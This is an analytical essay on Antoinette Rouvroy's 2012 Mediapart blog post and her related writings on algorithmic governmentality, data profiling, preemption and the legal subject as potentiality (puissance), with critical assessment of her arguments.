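# Antoinette Rouvroy's 2012 Mediapart essay on algorithmic governmentality and the subject as potentiality

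## The essay, its background and its readers

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy published the essay "Mise en (n)ombres de la vie même" on 27 August 2012 on her blog at Mediapart, a French news site. The essay is about what she calls algorithmic governmentality, which means steering people by acting in advance on what data suggest they might do, without appealing to their understanding or will. She argues that this kind of government bypasses people as subjects, so philosophers and lawyers need to rethink the subject as potentiality (in French, *puissance*).

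The essay is one of several texts in which Rouvroy developed the same argument between 2010 and 2017, sometimes alone and sometimes with the Belgian political philosopher Thomas Berns. Only the title, the date and the outline of the thesis come from the essay itself. The steps of the argument described below come from the other texts, each named and dated where it is used.

Rouvroy took her doctorate in law at the European University Institute, according to *Antoinette Rouvroy*, a short biography on the website of transmediale, the Berlin media-art festival. She holds a permanent research post from the Belgian National Fund for Scientific Research and works in the law faculty of the University of Namur, at a research centre on information, law and society. In an interview, *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) recalls that she first studied the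 "predictive" promise of genetic tests and how it would affect equality of opportunity in jobs and insurance, the subject of her 2007 book *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance*. When she turned to large-scale data, most of the alarm she heard was about the protection of personal data, but she thought the main problem was how automated statistics change the way norms work and the way people come to obey them.

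The earlier work on genetics influenced the later work on data. In a footnote to *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, Rouvroy and Berns (2010) compare the two fields directly. Enthusiasts for genetics had treated the genome as a "memory of the future", all the more trustworthy because nobody could see it with the naked eye. Rouvroy and Berns apply the same phrase to the mass of data that organisations now hold about a population.

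Rouvroy published the essay as a blog post on Mediapart, a subscription-funded online newspaper co-founded by the journalist Edwy Plenel. Mediapart's journalists write its news articles and its editors take responsibility for them, but subscribers can also post under their own names on blogs that the site hosts. The newsroom neither commissions nor edits these posts, so the essay had no editorial or peer review, and its presence on the site does not indicate that Mediapart's journalists selected it.

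The post's web address contains the start of a subtitle, "face à la gouvernementalité algorithmique" (in the face of algorithmic governmentality), but cuts off partway through the last word, so the subtitle may continue. The main title is a pun. "Mise en nombres" means putting into numbers, and "la vie même" means life itself. Without the bracketed n, the first phrase becomes "mise en ombres", putting into shadows. The two phrases sound the same in spoken French because the n of "en" carries over to the vowel of "ombres", so only the written bracket shows the second meaning.

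Rouvroy used the image of the shadow before she made the pun in the 2012 title. In 2010 she and Berns wrote that the new statistical power makes individuals visible in finer detail than ever, but also plunges "dans l'ombre" (into the shadow) much of what nobody can translate into digital data. The shadow in that passage is what the data leave out. Rouvroy (2017), in *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, repeats "mise en nombres de la vie même" without the bracket, but now the numbers themselves are the shadow, because she compares a person's statistical profile to a shadow that never quite fits and always keeps a length ahead of its prey. The 2012 title can be read in either sense.

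### The ideas behind it

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault developed the term *governmentality* in his lectures of the late 1970s. It covers how states and others steer people's conduct by means other than direct command. A priest who hears confession, a school that runs on a timetable and an insurer who charges smokers more all shape what people do without needing to issue orders enforced by police. Foucault held that each way of governing comes with its own way of knowing the governed, so a historian cannot describe one without the other. He also held that power is a relation rather than a possession, and that it always produces some resistance in those subject to it.

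Foucault's followers use several lists of the forms government has taken. In the 2016 interview Rouvroy names sovereignty, which puts to death or lets live; discipline, which gets individuals to internalize norms; and biopower, which manages the life of populations. Her view of where algorithmic governmentality fits in this series has shifted somewhat. In 2010 she and Berns called it incommensurable with the arts of government Foucault had described. By 2016 she said it came after the older regimes without wholly replacing them. The later version is milder and much easier to defend, since courts, prisons and schools still exist.

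Rouvroy is writing about *data mining* and the profiles it produces. She and Berns take their definition from a 2004 report by the audit office of the US Congress, which describes data mining as the use of database techniques, such as statistical modelling, to find hidden patterns in data and infer rules that predict future results. The report lists uses ranging from improving services to detecting fraud and possible terrorists. Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, though they warn that the division is artificial. First, organisations store data in bulk, with no fixed purpose. Software then looks for correlations, or features that tend to occur together, and produces a *profile*, which is a pattern of behaviour found across many people's data, such as that of the likely tax fraudster. Finally, an official, a firm or a machine matches an individual to the profile and acts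 on the match.

Suppose the records of a million borrowers show more defaults among people who move house often and shop late at night. A lender can then charge a new applicant more for doing both, without knowing why the link holds or looking at how this applicant has repaid past loans. Everyone with the listed features gets the same prediction. Rouvroy calls this kind of knowledge data behaviourism (*comportementalisme numérique*) because it relies on correlations between bits of behaviour and leaves aside both causes and intentions. She and Berns also repeat an observation from Ian Ayres's popular book *Super Crunchers* (2007), that a simple algorithm with a great deal of data predicts better than a sophisticated one with little. It interests them mainly as a clue that the strength of this knowledge comes from the amount of data and has little to do with explanation.

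The last idea depends on a distinction between two French words that English translates as "power". *Pouvoir* is the power that a minister or an employer has over others, and "le pouvoir" can mean the government. *Puissance* here means capacity. An acorn is potentially an oak, or an oak "en puissance". Applied to people, the word means the capacity to act or not to act, which they keep whatever they do. Someone who can swim but stays on the beach still has this capacity, which includes being able not to swim.

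In *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit*, Rouvroy (2011) traces the notion of potentiality to Spinoza's Latin term *potentia*, which she takes by way of the contemporary philosophers Pierre Macherey and Giorgio Agamben. She also draws on what Gilles Deleuze called the virtual and what the philosopher Boyan Manchev calls recalcitrance, the way living people exceed or resist any attempt to organise them completely.

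### Where it falls in her work

Rouvroy was using the term "gouvernementalité algorithmique" well before August 2012. It appears in her 2010 article with Berns, published in *Multitudes*, a French journal of politics and philosophy, as part of a group of articles on control and "sousveillance" (watching the watchers from below). Rouvroy and Berns set aside the usual complaint about privacy in the first sentence, and treat mass recording and profiling more as tools of a change in how people are governed than as a threat to privacy. *Multitudes* is read by activists and artists as well as academics, but the article is scholarly and footnoted, and anyone who has not read some Foucault will find it difficult.

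In the same year she wrote two shorter pieces for people outside philosophy. Rouvroy (2010), *La "digitalisation de la vie même"*, is a two-page article in a journal for librarians and other information professionals. The other piece, written for the general public, appeared on 10 September 2010 in the magazine of a federation of Brussels residents' groups. Its title translates as "Against the digitalisation of life itself: in praise of recalcitrance", and it opens Bruxelles en mouvements' *Les technologies de contrôle et les réponses citoyennes* (2010), a dossier on surveillance technology.

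The rest of the dossier consists of reports on local campaigns. In one, some fifteen people walk around the commune of Saint-Gilles with a GPS and a wifi detector and count nearly 150 surveillance cameras in an hour. The law required owners to declare their cameras, but they had declared only about twenty. Other reports cover a collective that campaigned for free public transport and an association that opposes electronic voting.

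Rouvroy fits her tone to this setting. She writes as "we", insists that we are not networks of data, and ends by urging readers to practise their utopias. *Puissance* is already the central word, though she uses it loosely. She says life has a *puissance* of recalcitrance, and a page later writes of the *puissance* of "deaf-mute" algorithms, where the word has its everyday sense of strength.

The article of April 2011 is academic again. It runs to 23 pages in *Dissensus*, the political philosophy journal of the University of Liège, and grew out of a seminar held there in November 2009. Rouvroy defends the slowness of law against data behaviourism and argues for a new conception of the subject of law, meaning the person addressed by the law, who is presumed able to understand, choose and answer for their acts. *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2012), is a book chapter for English-speaking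 scholars of law and technology from the same year as the essay.

The longest of the French articles, *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013), appeared a few months after the Mediapart post. It runs to 34 pages in *Réseaux*, an academic journal on communication and technology, and covers algorithmic governmentality and the prospects of emancipation from it.

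The term "algorithmic governmentality" and the call to rethink the subject were both in print by the spring of 2011. The essay's new element was its place of publication, a national news site in France. Rouvroy had already presented the argument to philosophers, jurists, information professionals and Brussels residents.

### Whether it widened her French readership

The move may have brought her new readers in France, though the best evidence for this dates from almost three years later. Hourdeaux (2015), in *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prédiction mais d'intervention »*, interviewed Rouvroy for Mediapart's newsroom on 25 May 2015. The first page of the published version includes a definition of algorithmic governmentality in Rouvroy's words and lists the essay's address among its links. Mediapart linked to the blog post even though half a dozen other texts were available by then,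 including the long *Réseaux* article. This suggests that the essay was still in circulation and that at least one newsroom considered it a suitable introduction.

The link is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it leads from one part of Mediapart to another, and newsrooms often find it convenient to link to their own sites. Mediapart also had a topical reason to talk to Rouvroy. The French parliament was debating an intelligence bill that spring that would let the security services use algorithms to look for signs of terrorism in internet traffic. Hourdeaux reports her objections that terrorist acts are so rare that there is little data to learn from, and that if the police stop people before they act, nobody can find out which of them were false alarms. An editor looking for a French-speaking critic of predictive algorithms had reason to call her even if she had never kept a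 blog.

Rouvroy had already received some attention in France before 2012. The journalist Sylvestre Huet had interviewed her for the national daily *Libération* about how people mind being watched less as they get used to it, and she refers to the interview in a note to her Brussels piece of September 2010. In June 2010 the literary scholar Yves Citton published a response to her *Multitudes* article, taking up its remark that profiles detach behaviour from any collective setting. He added that this loss must also empty us of any intention of our own, which Rouvroy quotes with approval in the *Dissensus* article.

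After the essay, Rouvroy reached French audiences in other ways. On 7 October 2014 she spoke at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, in a seminar series organised by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. The talk appeared in French as *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015) and in English as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). In January 2015 the journalist Pierre Alonso turned to her to help explain mass data collection to readers of the French site Article 11, and April, an association that promotes free software, included the piece in its press review.

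By comparison, there is little evidence of a response to the essay itself. A search for its title finds only the Mediapart link, with no reposts, reader comments or citations. This is weak evidence that the essay was ignored, because such searches easily miss the bibliographies of books and articles, where a scholar would cite a blog post. Comments under a 2012 post may also no longer be online or may never have been indexed.

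A Mediapart blog might have suited Rouvroy because her prose is dense and she could publish there without an editor's approval. In February 2016, when she had been working on the subject for several years, Quentin Noirfalisse interviewed her for a newspaper with a general readership, which never ran the interview. Rouvroy published a longer version in *La Revue nouvelle*, a Belgian review, with a note attributing the refusal to an incompatibility of tone.

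The essay may well have won Rouvroy readers in France, but nobody can say how many found her through it and how many through the journal articles and interviews. No count of the post's readers is available, nor is any figure for her French readership before and after August 2012. Even with both figures, a rise after that date would be hard to attribute. The *Réseaux* article, which scholars who write in French about algorithmic governmentality commonly cite, came out within months of the essay. The Paris talk and the press interviews followed, at a time when the surveillance debate gave French readers other reasons to look for her work.

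## How data are said to govern without addressing anyone

Rouvroy thinks organisations that govern through data do not need the understanding and choice that the law presumes in people. In the definition Hourdeaux printed in 2015, these organisations reach individuals only through alerts that trigger reflexes.

### From traces to profiles

In their 2013 article, Rouvroy and Berns examine how little the collection, search and use of data each require from the person concerned.

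Governments collect data for security and to manage their spending, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals put a good deal on social networks themselves. Most of what they store is trivial, such as a purchase, a journey or the use of a word. Nobody steals these traces, but Rouvroy and Berns describe them as abandoned rather than given. Consent means little here, because the eventual use depends on what other data the traces are later combined with, which nobody knows at the time of collection. Each item also loses its context, so it no longer means anything by itself. That is partly why people don't mind leaving it behind, and also why it looks more reliable than testimony.

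In a note to the 2011 article, Rouvroy distinguishes this from ordinary surveillance. Police who put a suspect under surveillance already have a reason to watch him, whereas an intelligence service that records everything starts with no suspect and hopes that cross-checking the mass of dull facts will reveal something suspicious. She admits the contrast is a caricature, but it explains why she thinks complaints about being watched are misdirected.

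Rouvroy and Berns see the sharpest break with older statistics in the search for correlations. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis, such as that damp housing causes asthma, and gathers figures to test it, whereas data-mining software generates hypotheses from the data. Rouvroy's 2011 article also compares data mining with benchmarking. If a ministry ranks hospitals by waiting time, the doctors can argue that waiting time is the wrong measure, because everyone knows that somebody chose it. Nobody negotiates a correlation, because it seems to have existed before a computer found it.

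Rouvroy and Berns don't object to correlations themselves, but they ask scientists and politicians to keep doubting whether a correlation is enough to act on, and to remember that it isn't a cause. They also point out a gap in the 1995 European data-protection directive, which protected people against significant decisions based only on automated processing. The directive covered only data about identifiable people, and profiling can work with anonymous data.

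An organisation may use a profile to grant a loan, price an insurance policy, decide on an operation or suggest a purchase. People can usually see the facts about themselves, but they rarely see the profile that an organisation applies to them. Rouvroy and Berns expect those who hold the profiles to act increasingly on people's surroundings rather than on people directly, by changing the price on the screen or the options in the list. This makes some kinds of disobedience very unlikely without anyone forbidding them.

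### Why the subject drops out

Rouvroy writes in 2011 that subjects exist in digital reality only below the level of the individual, as pieces in various databases, or above it, as members of a set. For the borrower who moves house often and shops late at night, each of these facts is a small fragment of her life, and the profile that links them to default describes a pattern across a million other borrowers. She may have moved to look after a sick parent, and she may shop at night because she works during the day. Such reasons belong to the level of the individual, and the lender never has to ask for them.

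Rouvroy and Berns reject the idea that data mining destroys subjects as firmly as they reject the opposite idea, that personalised services have put the individual at the centre of everything. Social networks even produce what they call "hyper-subjects", people for whom working on their own identity has become a reason for living. People still understand and want things, but those who govern them no longer have to appeal to their understanding or their will. People therefore have few occasions to become subjects by answering for themselves. A believer at confession had to examine her conscience and commit herself to what she said. Even the "average man" of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave people a standard they could measure themselves against and reject. Nobody has this sort of relation with their "statistical double", Rouvroy and Berns's term for the set of correlations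 that stands in for a person. They think the problem with the double is how detached it is from the person, which is nearly the opposite of a complaint about lost privacy.

The detachment also isolates people. Ethnic profiling uses a category that its victims recognise and share, so they can find one another and object together. Data mining treats "the businessman and the cleaning lady, the Sikh and the Icelander" alike, and groups them by combinations of traits that have no name or history. In the 2017 lecture, Rouvroy gives the example of an online bookshop that recommends the same title to everyone who bought a certain book. These readers will never meet, and each is "a multitude, but without others".

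In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy says that whether the algorithms work is not crucial for her purposes. She asks what efforts of judgement people spare themselves by relying on them, and what is lost as a result. This is a fair way to frame the question, and it protects her from the objection that many profiles are bad. But her argument still depends on how organisations use the profiles, and she is more cautious about this in conversation than in her articles. She told Hourdeaux that some systems only inform a human decision-maker, others recommend, and a few come close to deciding. Her example of a recommendation is parole, where officials in the United States and Belgium sometimes consult models that estimate the risk of reoffending. An officer who releases a prisoner against the model's advice takes an enormous personal risk. Rouvroy attributes the pressure on the officer to social,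 legal and hierarchical conditions, not to the technology. The prisoner can still explain himself to somebody, though his explanation may count for less than it did. How far the subject is excluded therefore seems to depend on the institution.

### Preemption and the plane ticket

Prevention acts on a suspected cause. A town council that thinks dark streets encourage burglary puts up lamps, and can later check whether it was right. Preemption, as Rouvroy describes it in 2011, begins when people have given up looking for causes but still want to act, so they target what somebody might do, regardless of what led up to it. In 2017 she mentions the many European projects that use algorithms to look for early signs of radicalisation, where the target is no longer anything a person has done.

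Rouvroy argues that profiling appeals to officials because causes and motives have come to look too complex to work out, not because officials have gone back to believing that the future is fixed. In the Mediapart interview, she applies this to life insurance. Insurers used to spread the cost of uncertainty across everyone who paid in. If they could mine internet data, their software might treat people who are ill, or women whose partners beat them, as already dead, and these people's premiums would rise steeply.

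A preemptive system is also hard to prove wrong. Rouvroy had told Mediapart that nobody can identify the false alarms when the police step in early. Rouvroy and Berns add that people who hunt for fraud or terrorism want to miss no real case, so they don't regard a false alarm as a failure. They also say that when a profile is wrong, the software uses the mistake to refine the next version, so errors never build up into a crisis that would make someone reconsider the whole approach.

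Rouvroy's usual illustration is a plane ticket. In the 2017 lecture, she has to get to Pisa in two days. Airline X offers her a seat for 100 euros. She checks airline Y, which charges 110, and goes straight back to X, where the price is now 105. She assumes other people have been buying seats and the price will keep rising, so she books. On Rouvroy's account, the airline has used her browsing and travel date to infer that she is short of time and will pay a little more. It also knows that someone who books three months ahead has time to look elsewhere.

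This example is only an illustration. Rouvroy calls it very trivial, names no airline and cites no test, and fares do sometimes rise for the reason the traveller guesses. The numbers also weaken it slightly, because at 105 euros airline X is still cheaper than its rival, and a traveller who thought about it might well buy the same ticket. Rouvroy and Berns gave a better version in 2013, in which the price goes from 180 euros to 230 within half an hour, and the traveller who switches to another computer with a different IP address finds it back at 180. A few minutes' thought would save her 50 euros, and the airline is counting on her not to take them. It doesn't need to persuade her of anything, because the price rise acts as an alert and she buys by reflex.

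The higher price was already set before she had decided. Rouvroy's 2017 lecture compares the profile to a shadow that keeps ahead of its prey, and she also compares it to a footprint that appears before the step. In light of these images, the second meaning of the essay's title is that people whose lives have become numbers keep meeting prices, offers and decisions that somebody has already fitted to a rough outline of them.

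### World and reality

Rouvroy opens the 2011 article with a distinction from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, which explains what she thinks is lost when the outline takes over. For Boltanski, "reality" is the ordered picture that institutions make of things, including the risks they have learned to calculate. The "world" is everything that happens, and nobody can describe all of it. The difference shows when something happens that the picture had no place for. If a firm's records have no category for sexual harassment, there is no harassment in the firm's reality. Then several women describe what has happened to them, and the managers have to change the categories. Rouvroy thinks all serious criticism needs this gap, because people who can't appeal to anything outside the official picture can only ask for a better place inside it.

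She fears that data mining closes the gap. Organisations record so much, with so little selection, that they begin to treat the records as the world and the patterns in them as reality. An odd event then no longer gives anyone a reason to rethink the categories, because software treats it as another data point and adjusts the profile.

But the gap can't really have closed, and Rouvroy knows this. In 2017 she observes that data record only what took place. Old dreams, past utopias and unrealized projects have no digital existence, and people draw much of their criticism of the present from them. Even in 2011 she mostly writes that things happen *as if* reality were simply given. She has good grounds to fear that people who work only from data will stop looking for what the data leave out.

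### No project and no resistance

The 2011 article's boldest claim is that algorithmic governmentality has neither "positivity" nor "negativity". Rouvroy uses "positivity" to mean anything people lay down after deciding or deliberating, such as a statute, a political programme or even an agenda. The only aim she finds is the purely defensive one of limiting uncertainty, which reduces governing to keeping things roughly as they are. If nobody has declared an aim, critics can't say that the government has failed to meet it.

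Rouvroy and Berns (2013) connect this with the missing hypothesis. They use "project" to mean something that people can try, get wrong and take up again in a different form. They regret the loss of plans that can fail more than the loss of plans that succeed, since a society makes its history partly out of its failures. Norms that software draws from behaviour and constantly revises never fail in this way.

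Negativity is the resistance that, for Foucault, every form of power produces within itself, as when pupils whisper in a school that insists on silence. Rouvroy argues that government by data is an exception, because it gives people no order to defy, and whatever they do differently goes back into the statistics and improves the next anticipation. She still believes in recalcitrance, but says it has to come from outside this system, from living bodies and from settings such as the courtroom.

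The break with Foucault is narrower than this suggests. He had also described "mechanisms of security", which manage a setting so that people and goods keep moving, without forbidding or prescribing anything. Rouvroy and Berns accept that algorithmic governmentality fits that description fairly well. The new claim is mainly about resistance, and Rouvroy's texts don't quite agree on it. In *The end(s) of critique* she suggests that profiling may make people less inclined to conform out of caution, because they can't adjust to norms they can't see. In 2015 she told Hourdeaux that anyone who knows she is under surveillance will necessarily conform, and that sending police into a neighbourhood changes how its residents behave. Each claim may be true of different systems. But people who conform because they know they are being watched have understood something and acted on it, as has the traveller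 who changes computers to get the old price back, and this makes them much like the subjects whom algorithmic governmentality supposedly bypasses.

### Who chooses the thresholds

The plane ticket example also counts against the claim that there is no project. The airline plainly has one, which is to sell each seat for as much as the passenger will pay. Someone there chose to log repeat visits, decided what marks a traveller as captive and set how far to raise the price. These decisions cast doubt on the claim that the norm has no author.

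Rouvroy and Berns anticipated the objection. Early in the 2013 article they deny that these systems arise independently of human intentions, and they add in a note that even "autonomous" machines carry their designers' expectations and views of the world. They don't pursue the point, but Rouvroy discusses it at much greater length in 2017. She explains that software that looks for correlations needs a threshold for how strong a correlation must be to count. Without one, it finds patterns in noise, much as someone lying on the grass finds animals in the clouds. Designers set the threshold, clean the data and choose the metrics, and people then have to interpret the results. She also says that the big technology companies use data to open up new possibilities, then immediately close them again for their own ends.

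She answers the objection by arguing that the appearance of neutrality protects the result. She imagines an employer who knows he has prejudices and turns to a recommendation system in order to be fairer. The system was trained on careers across the industry, where men hold most of the well-paid senior posts. The data don't show why, and nobody tries to find out. When the system recommends against hiring or promoting a woman, nobody has to say that it is because she is a woman. The employer can tell himself that he isn't a misogynist, since the algorithm did the calculation and has no feelings about women. The old norm still applies, but it is harder to challenge than when he applied it himself.

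This works as a defence of the claim about authorship, and it refines what Rouvroy wrote in 2011, that no concrete figure any longer "assumes" the authority behind the norm. The French verb *assumer* means to take something on and answer for it. A norm may have a dozen authors and still have nobody who will answer for it. The recruitment case shows how this happens.

Rouvroy's 2011 claim that algorithmic governmentality is almost by nature without a project is harder to defend. She concluded that nobody could judge how effective it is, but the airline can count its takings and the employer can see whether his recruits are any good. *The end(s) of critique* already allows that operators check whether their systems work as intended. In 2017 she speaks more modestly of a "non projet de société", the absence of a project for society, which leaves room for any number of private ones. In *La vie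 n'est pas donnée*, Rouvroy (2016) describes the new norms as immunising a calculable present, and in the subtitle of *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, Rouvroy (2016) asks whether algorithmic governmentality is an immune strategy of capitalism and neoliberalism. If it is a strategy, it serves somebody's purposes, and the 2011 claim is too strong as it stands.

A weaker version is still true: the people with these purposes don't have to state them in public, where those affected could argue back. Rouvroy's practical advice fits this version much better than the original. She told Hourdeaux she had proposed to the Council of Europe that people who use such algorithms be held responsible for them. If a job applicant from a minority suspected discrimination, the company would have to prove that its decision was objective, and so give its reasons.

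## The subject as the capacity to act or not to act

Rouvroy answers this diagnosis in the essay's full subtitle, which ends "repenser le sujet de droit comme puissance" (rethink the subject of law as potentiality). The subtitle appears in this form in the bibliography of Rouvroy and Berns's 2013 article, which links to a copy of the essay in an online repository. She argues for this idea most fully in the *Dissensus* article of April 2011, and she reworked the argument in 2013 and 2017.

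### A useful fiction

Rouvroy objects that government by data bypasses free and rational individuals, but she argues in 2011 that there are no such individuals to bring back, because the autonomous person whom the law presumes was only ever a fiction, though a necessary one. For example, when a tenant signs a lease without reading it, a court will usually treat her as if she had understood and chosen every clause. The judge needn't believe this, but nobody could run a system of contracts without assuming something like it. Rouvroy takes the point from Jean-Pierre Cléro, who writes on Jeremy Bentham's theory of fictions. Cléro grants that philosophers can dispute whether the self is a single, lasting thing, but doubts that anyone could reorganise law or ethics without the notion of a person.

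She also draws on Louis Althusser, Judith Butler, Foucault and Jacques Derrida, who all denied that subjects exist before something makes them subjects. Althusser held that people become subjects when an ideology hails them, and Butler that they become subjects by giving an account of themselves. Rouvroy concludes that a subject is a process. In a footnote she quotes Deleuze's image of a stream that digs its own bed as it goes.

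On this point she disagrees with Agamben, on whom she otherwise relies. He feared that ethics would collapse once people's identity rested on fingerprints and genetic codes, which they never chose and can't distance themselves from. Rouvroy replies that people's moral capacities may be intact even if nobody governs by appealing to them. She therefore needs a definition of the subject that doesn't depend on how rational or moral anyone is.

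Rouvroy locates the subject in *puissance*, or potentiality, which for a person facing the law means being able to obey or not to obey. A man who has always paid his bus fare and a habitual fare-dodger could each have paid or dodged this morning's fare, even though their profiles would be very different.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2011 Rouvroy treated several philosophers' terms as names for the same thing, the excess of the world over reality. Spinoza's *potentia* is a power that living things have of their own, without a ruler conferring it. She took from Deleuze's "virtual" the idea that the present contains more than anyone has yet realised, so people, stretched between memories and projects, never fit wholly inside it. Agamben's contribution is unused capacity, including the capacity not to act. Hannah Arendt's "natality" is the fact that every birth brings into the world someone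 who can begin something new, and it assured Rouvroy that spontaneity will always at least partly escape preemption.

These ideas are less compatible than she suggests. Spinoza thought that a thing's power is always exercised as fully as circumstances allow, which leaves little room for an unused capacity. The idea of an ability to refrain comes from Aristotle by way of Agamben, and it is the one her legal argument depends on. Arendt's point differs from both, since a person who is able to refrain may still never surprise anyone.

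*Puissance* also differs from "potential" in the sense that coaches and teachers use, though the two are easy to confuse. *Des machines et des hommes* (Rouvroy and Ehrenberg, 2021), a debate published in a French psychiatry journal, includes both ideas. The sociologist Alain Ehrenberg described a modern "ideal of hidden potential", according to which everyone, however ill or disabled, has resources to turn into achievements. He gave the example of a hospital workshop in Nantes where autistic teenagers program a small robot to act out a story they have made up, and their families discover abilities they hadn't suspected. This kind of potential matters because someone may realise it. *Puissance* includes being able to leave it unrealised, so a teenager who refused to touch the robot would also have *puissance*.

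### Laws that leave room to disobey

Rouvroy's argument from law starts with *Nomography*, Bentham's treatise on how to write laws, which observes that a law contains two rules for different people. A law against theft forbids citizens to steal and tells judges what penalty to impose on those who do. The second rule only makes sense if citizens can still steal. Rouvroy infers that the threat of a penalty changes the consequences of disobedience but not the ability to disobey. Someone who weighs the risk and decides to obey fully keeps that ability. Rouvroy thinks the possibility of disobedience, usually seen as a weakness of the law, is part of its dignity.

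In a footnote, Rouvroy contrasts legal rules with rules that engineers build into objects. A statute never physically stops anyone from doing what it forbids, but a device can.

Speed limits illustrate this, though the example isn't Rouvroy's. Suppose a driver does 150 kilometres an hour on a motorway with a limit of 120 because her passenger is bleeding badly. The police fine her, and she contests the fine in court, which may excuse her once she explains the emergency. If enough drivers bring similar cases, legislators may write an exception into the law. Now suppose the manufacturer has fitted a limiter that prevents the car from going faster than 120. The driver has broken no rule, so nobody summons her or asks about the passenger, and legislators have no case to learn from.

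The limiter would also save people who would have been hit by drivers speeding for worse reasons, and Rouvroy doesn't weigh this in her argument. The important difference is whether those who enforce a rule leave people able to break it and explain themselves, not whether they use law or technology. The law takes away most of a person's options when it puts them in a prison cell, while a limiter that drivers can override by pressing harder still leaves them the choice to speed.

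A driver can still find out what rule a fixed limiter applies, as she can with a law. Rouvroy and Berns point out that legislators publish a law before anyone acts on it, while nobody states a statistical norm in advance, because people's behaviour keeps changing it. A limiter closer to profiling would set each driver's top speed overnight from the records of similar drivers, so she would have no number stated in advance to object to.

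### Giving an account afterwards

The title of the 2011 article plays on the French verb *éprouver*, which means to test, to put through an ordeal and to feel. Rouvroy uses it to say that people feel the law because it interrupts them, as it does at a trial, and that the legal system lets them test its own products through trials, other court challenges and new legislation.

A defendant has to say why she acted as she did. For Rouvroy, the defendant may not be reporting an intention she had all along, since people often act without controlling what moves them. Rouvroy writes of what it "happened" to someone to do or not do. By telling the story afterwards, the defendant connects scattered events, recognises the act as hers and becomes its author. Rouvroy borrows from the Austrian novelist Robert Musil a distinction between causes, which explain how an act came about, and motives, which give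 it a meaning. In daily life people seldom state their motives until somebody asks, and for Rouvroy they become subjects by answering. Even the possibility of being summoned has some of this effect.

Rouvroy explains what is at risk here with a remark Walter Benjamin made in 1933. Soldiers had come back from the First World War unable to tell anyone what they had lived through, and Benjamin wrote that experience had fallen in value. Rouvroy thinks the same has happened to causes and intentions, which people have less use for when they can consult a profile. She says causes and intentions still matter in places such as the courtroom, the theatre and the laboratory, where researchers test objects.

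This is a flattering picture of the courts. Many defendants say nothing on their lawyer's advice, or say what the lawyer thinks will work. Rouvroy makes a good case for hearings, but she also wants to base the legal subject on the ability to give an act a meaning afterwards, whether or not it was intentional. Judges rely on intention to tell a murder from an accident, and she doesn't explain how they would manage without it.

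The same reasoning leads her to defend features of the law that reformers usually want to fix. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy argues that the law's inefficiency and lateness give people the time and the setting to contest norms. The 2011 article also defends the law's selectivity. A court that tries a man for stealing a bicycle asks about the bicycle and ignores what he eats and whom he phones at night. Everything the court leaves out stays in what Boltanski calls the world, from which something new can still come. Time limits also keep people from having to answer for their whole past forever, because prosecutors can't bring a charge after a certain number of years. In effect, she says, the law gives people a right to be forgotten by default and lets them throw the dice again.

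Rouvroy is most persuasive on selectivity and time limits, which protect people from a complete and permanent record. Her defence of delay goes too far when she extends it to court backlogs. A judge can use a week to think through a hard case, but nobody is reflecting on a case while it waits two years to be heard, and the defendant may spend those years in custody.

### Relations and the "disparate"

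In the 2011 text, potentiality belongs to a person who faces the law. In the 2013 article, Rouvroy and Berns look for it in the relations between people. They start from Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher. He thought that individuals and their surroundings take shape together, out of a tension between things that don't yet fit, and denied that individuals exist before their relations. He called this tension *disparation*, a term from the study of vision. Each eye receives a slightly different flat image, and the viewer sees depth because the two don't match.

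Data mining might look like Simondon's philosophy put into practice, since it works on relations and ignores individuals. It also resembles the "rhizome", the network without centre or hierarchy that Deleuze and Félix Guattari contrasted with tree-like orders. Rouvroy and Berns take the resemblance seriously but don't welcome it. The software absorbs whatever doesn't fit, so the tension that Simondon thought necessary never builds up.

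Rouvroy and Berns worry that a person's profiles relate her to nobody else, and that personalised offers reach people before they have formed a desire of their own. They also worry that nobody becomes anything through the relations, such as part of a people with a shared project. They grant that data mining frees people from old hierarchies, including the one that put the "normal man" at the top, but they don't think this counts as freedom in the strong sense.

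Rouvroy concludes that we need to save "the common", a place where people appear before one another and have to talk because they don't coincide. A dispute over an eviction may illustrate what she means. The flat is a home to the tenant and an asset to the landlord, and no single scale measures both. If the two have to face each other, they may settle on something neither had thought of, such as the tenant repairing the roof in place of the rent he owes. If the landlord's software counts the days of arrears and blocks the lease renewal, they never have that conversation, and their differences remain but no longer lead to anything new.

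This adds to the 2011 argument by explaining why a person can't fully exercise the capacity alone. But Rouvroy and Berns admit that they haven't resolved the questions they raise. They say that people need "disparate" orders of things, without saying how much disparity is enough or who should maintain it.

### Reticence

In the 2017 lecture, Rouvroy returns to the individual in plainer terms. She first rejects the easy contrast between free humans and automatic machines. Freedom can't simply be the absence of automatism, because someone who reads fluently or plays the violin well depends on many acquired reflexes and could not form new intentions without them. The law still needs its fiction of understanding and will, she says, but the subject's centre of gravity lies in two other abilities: reticence, or holding back from what one could do, and speaking for oneself about what makes one act,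 even though nobody fully controls it.

Reticence also covers how people present themselves. Rouvroy says she isn't the same in front of an audience as she is with her children. People edit themselves, partly out of courtesy and partly because they are unfinished, or as she puts it, "I am not a fact, I am a process." Organisations that gather data from all these settings bypass this editing.

Rouvroy argues that profiles miss reticence because data only ever record what people have done. Taken literally, this is too strong, since online shops can log abandoned baskets, and in her own example of the plane ticket the airline notices that the traveller has left without buying. But the airline can't tell from the log whether she decided against the ticket or was interrupted. A forecast that seventy in a hundred similar travellers will buy also doesn't affect any one traveller's ability to walk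 away.

Rouvroy's plane ticket example suggests a better version of her point. She describes the traveller who keeps hesitating as "réticente", so the airline does take the traveller's reticence into account, as something to overcome.

### What could be lost

Rouvroy makes two claims about potentiality that are hard to reconcile. In 2011 she writes that radical uncertainty has always existed and always will, and in a 2021 debate with Ehrenberg she calls it "incompressible", meaning that the possible always exceeds the probable. But she also writes in 2011 that preemption eradicates potentiality, and her article with Berns describes a present purged of it in advance. If potentiality always escapes calculation, it is unclear what preemption threatens.

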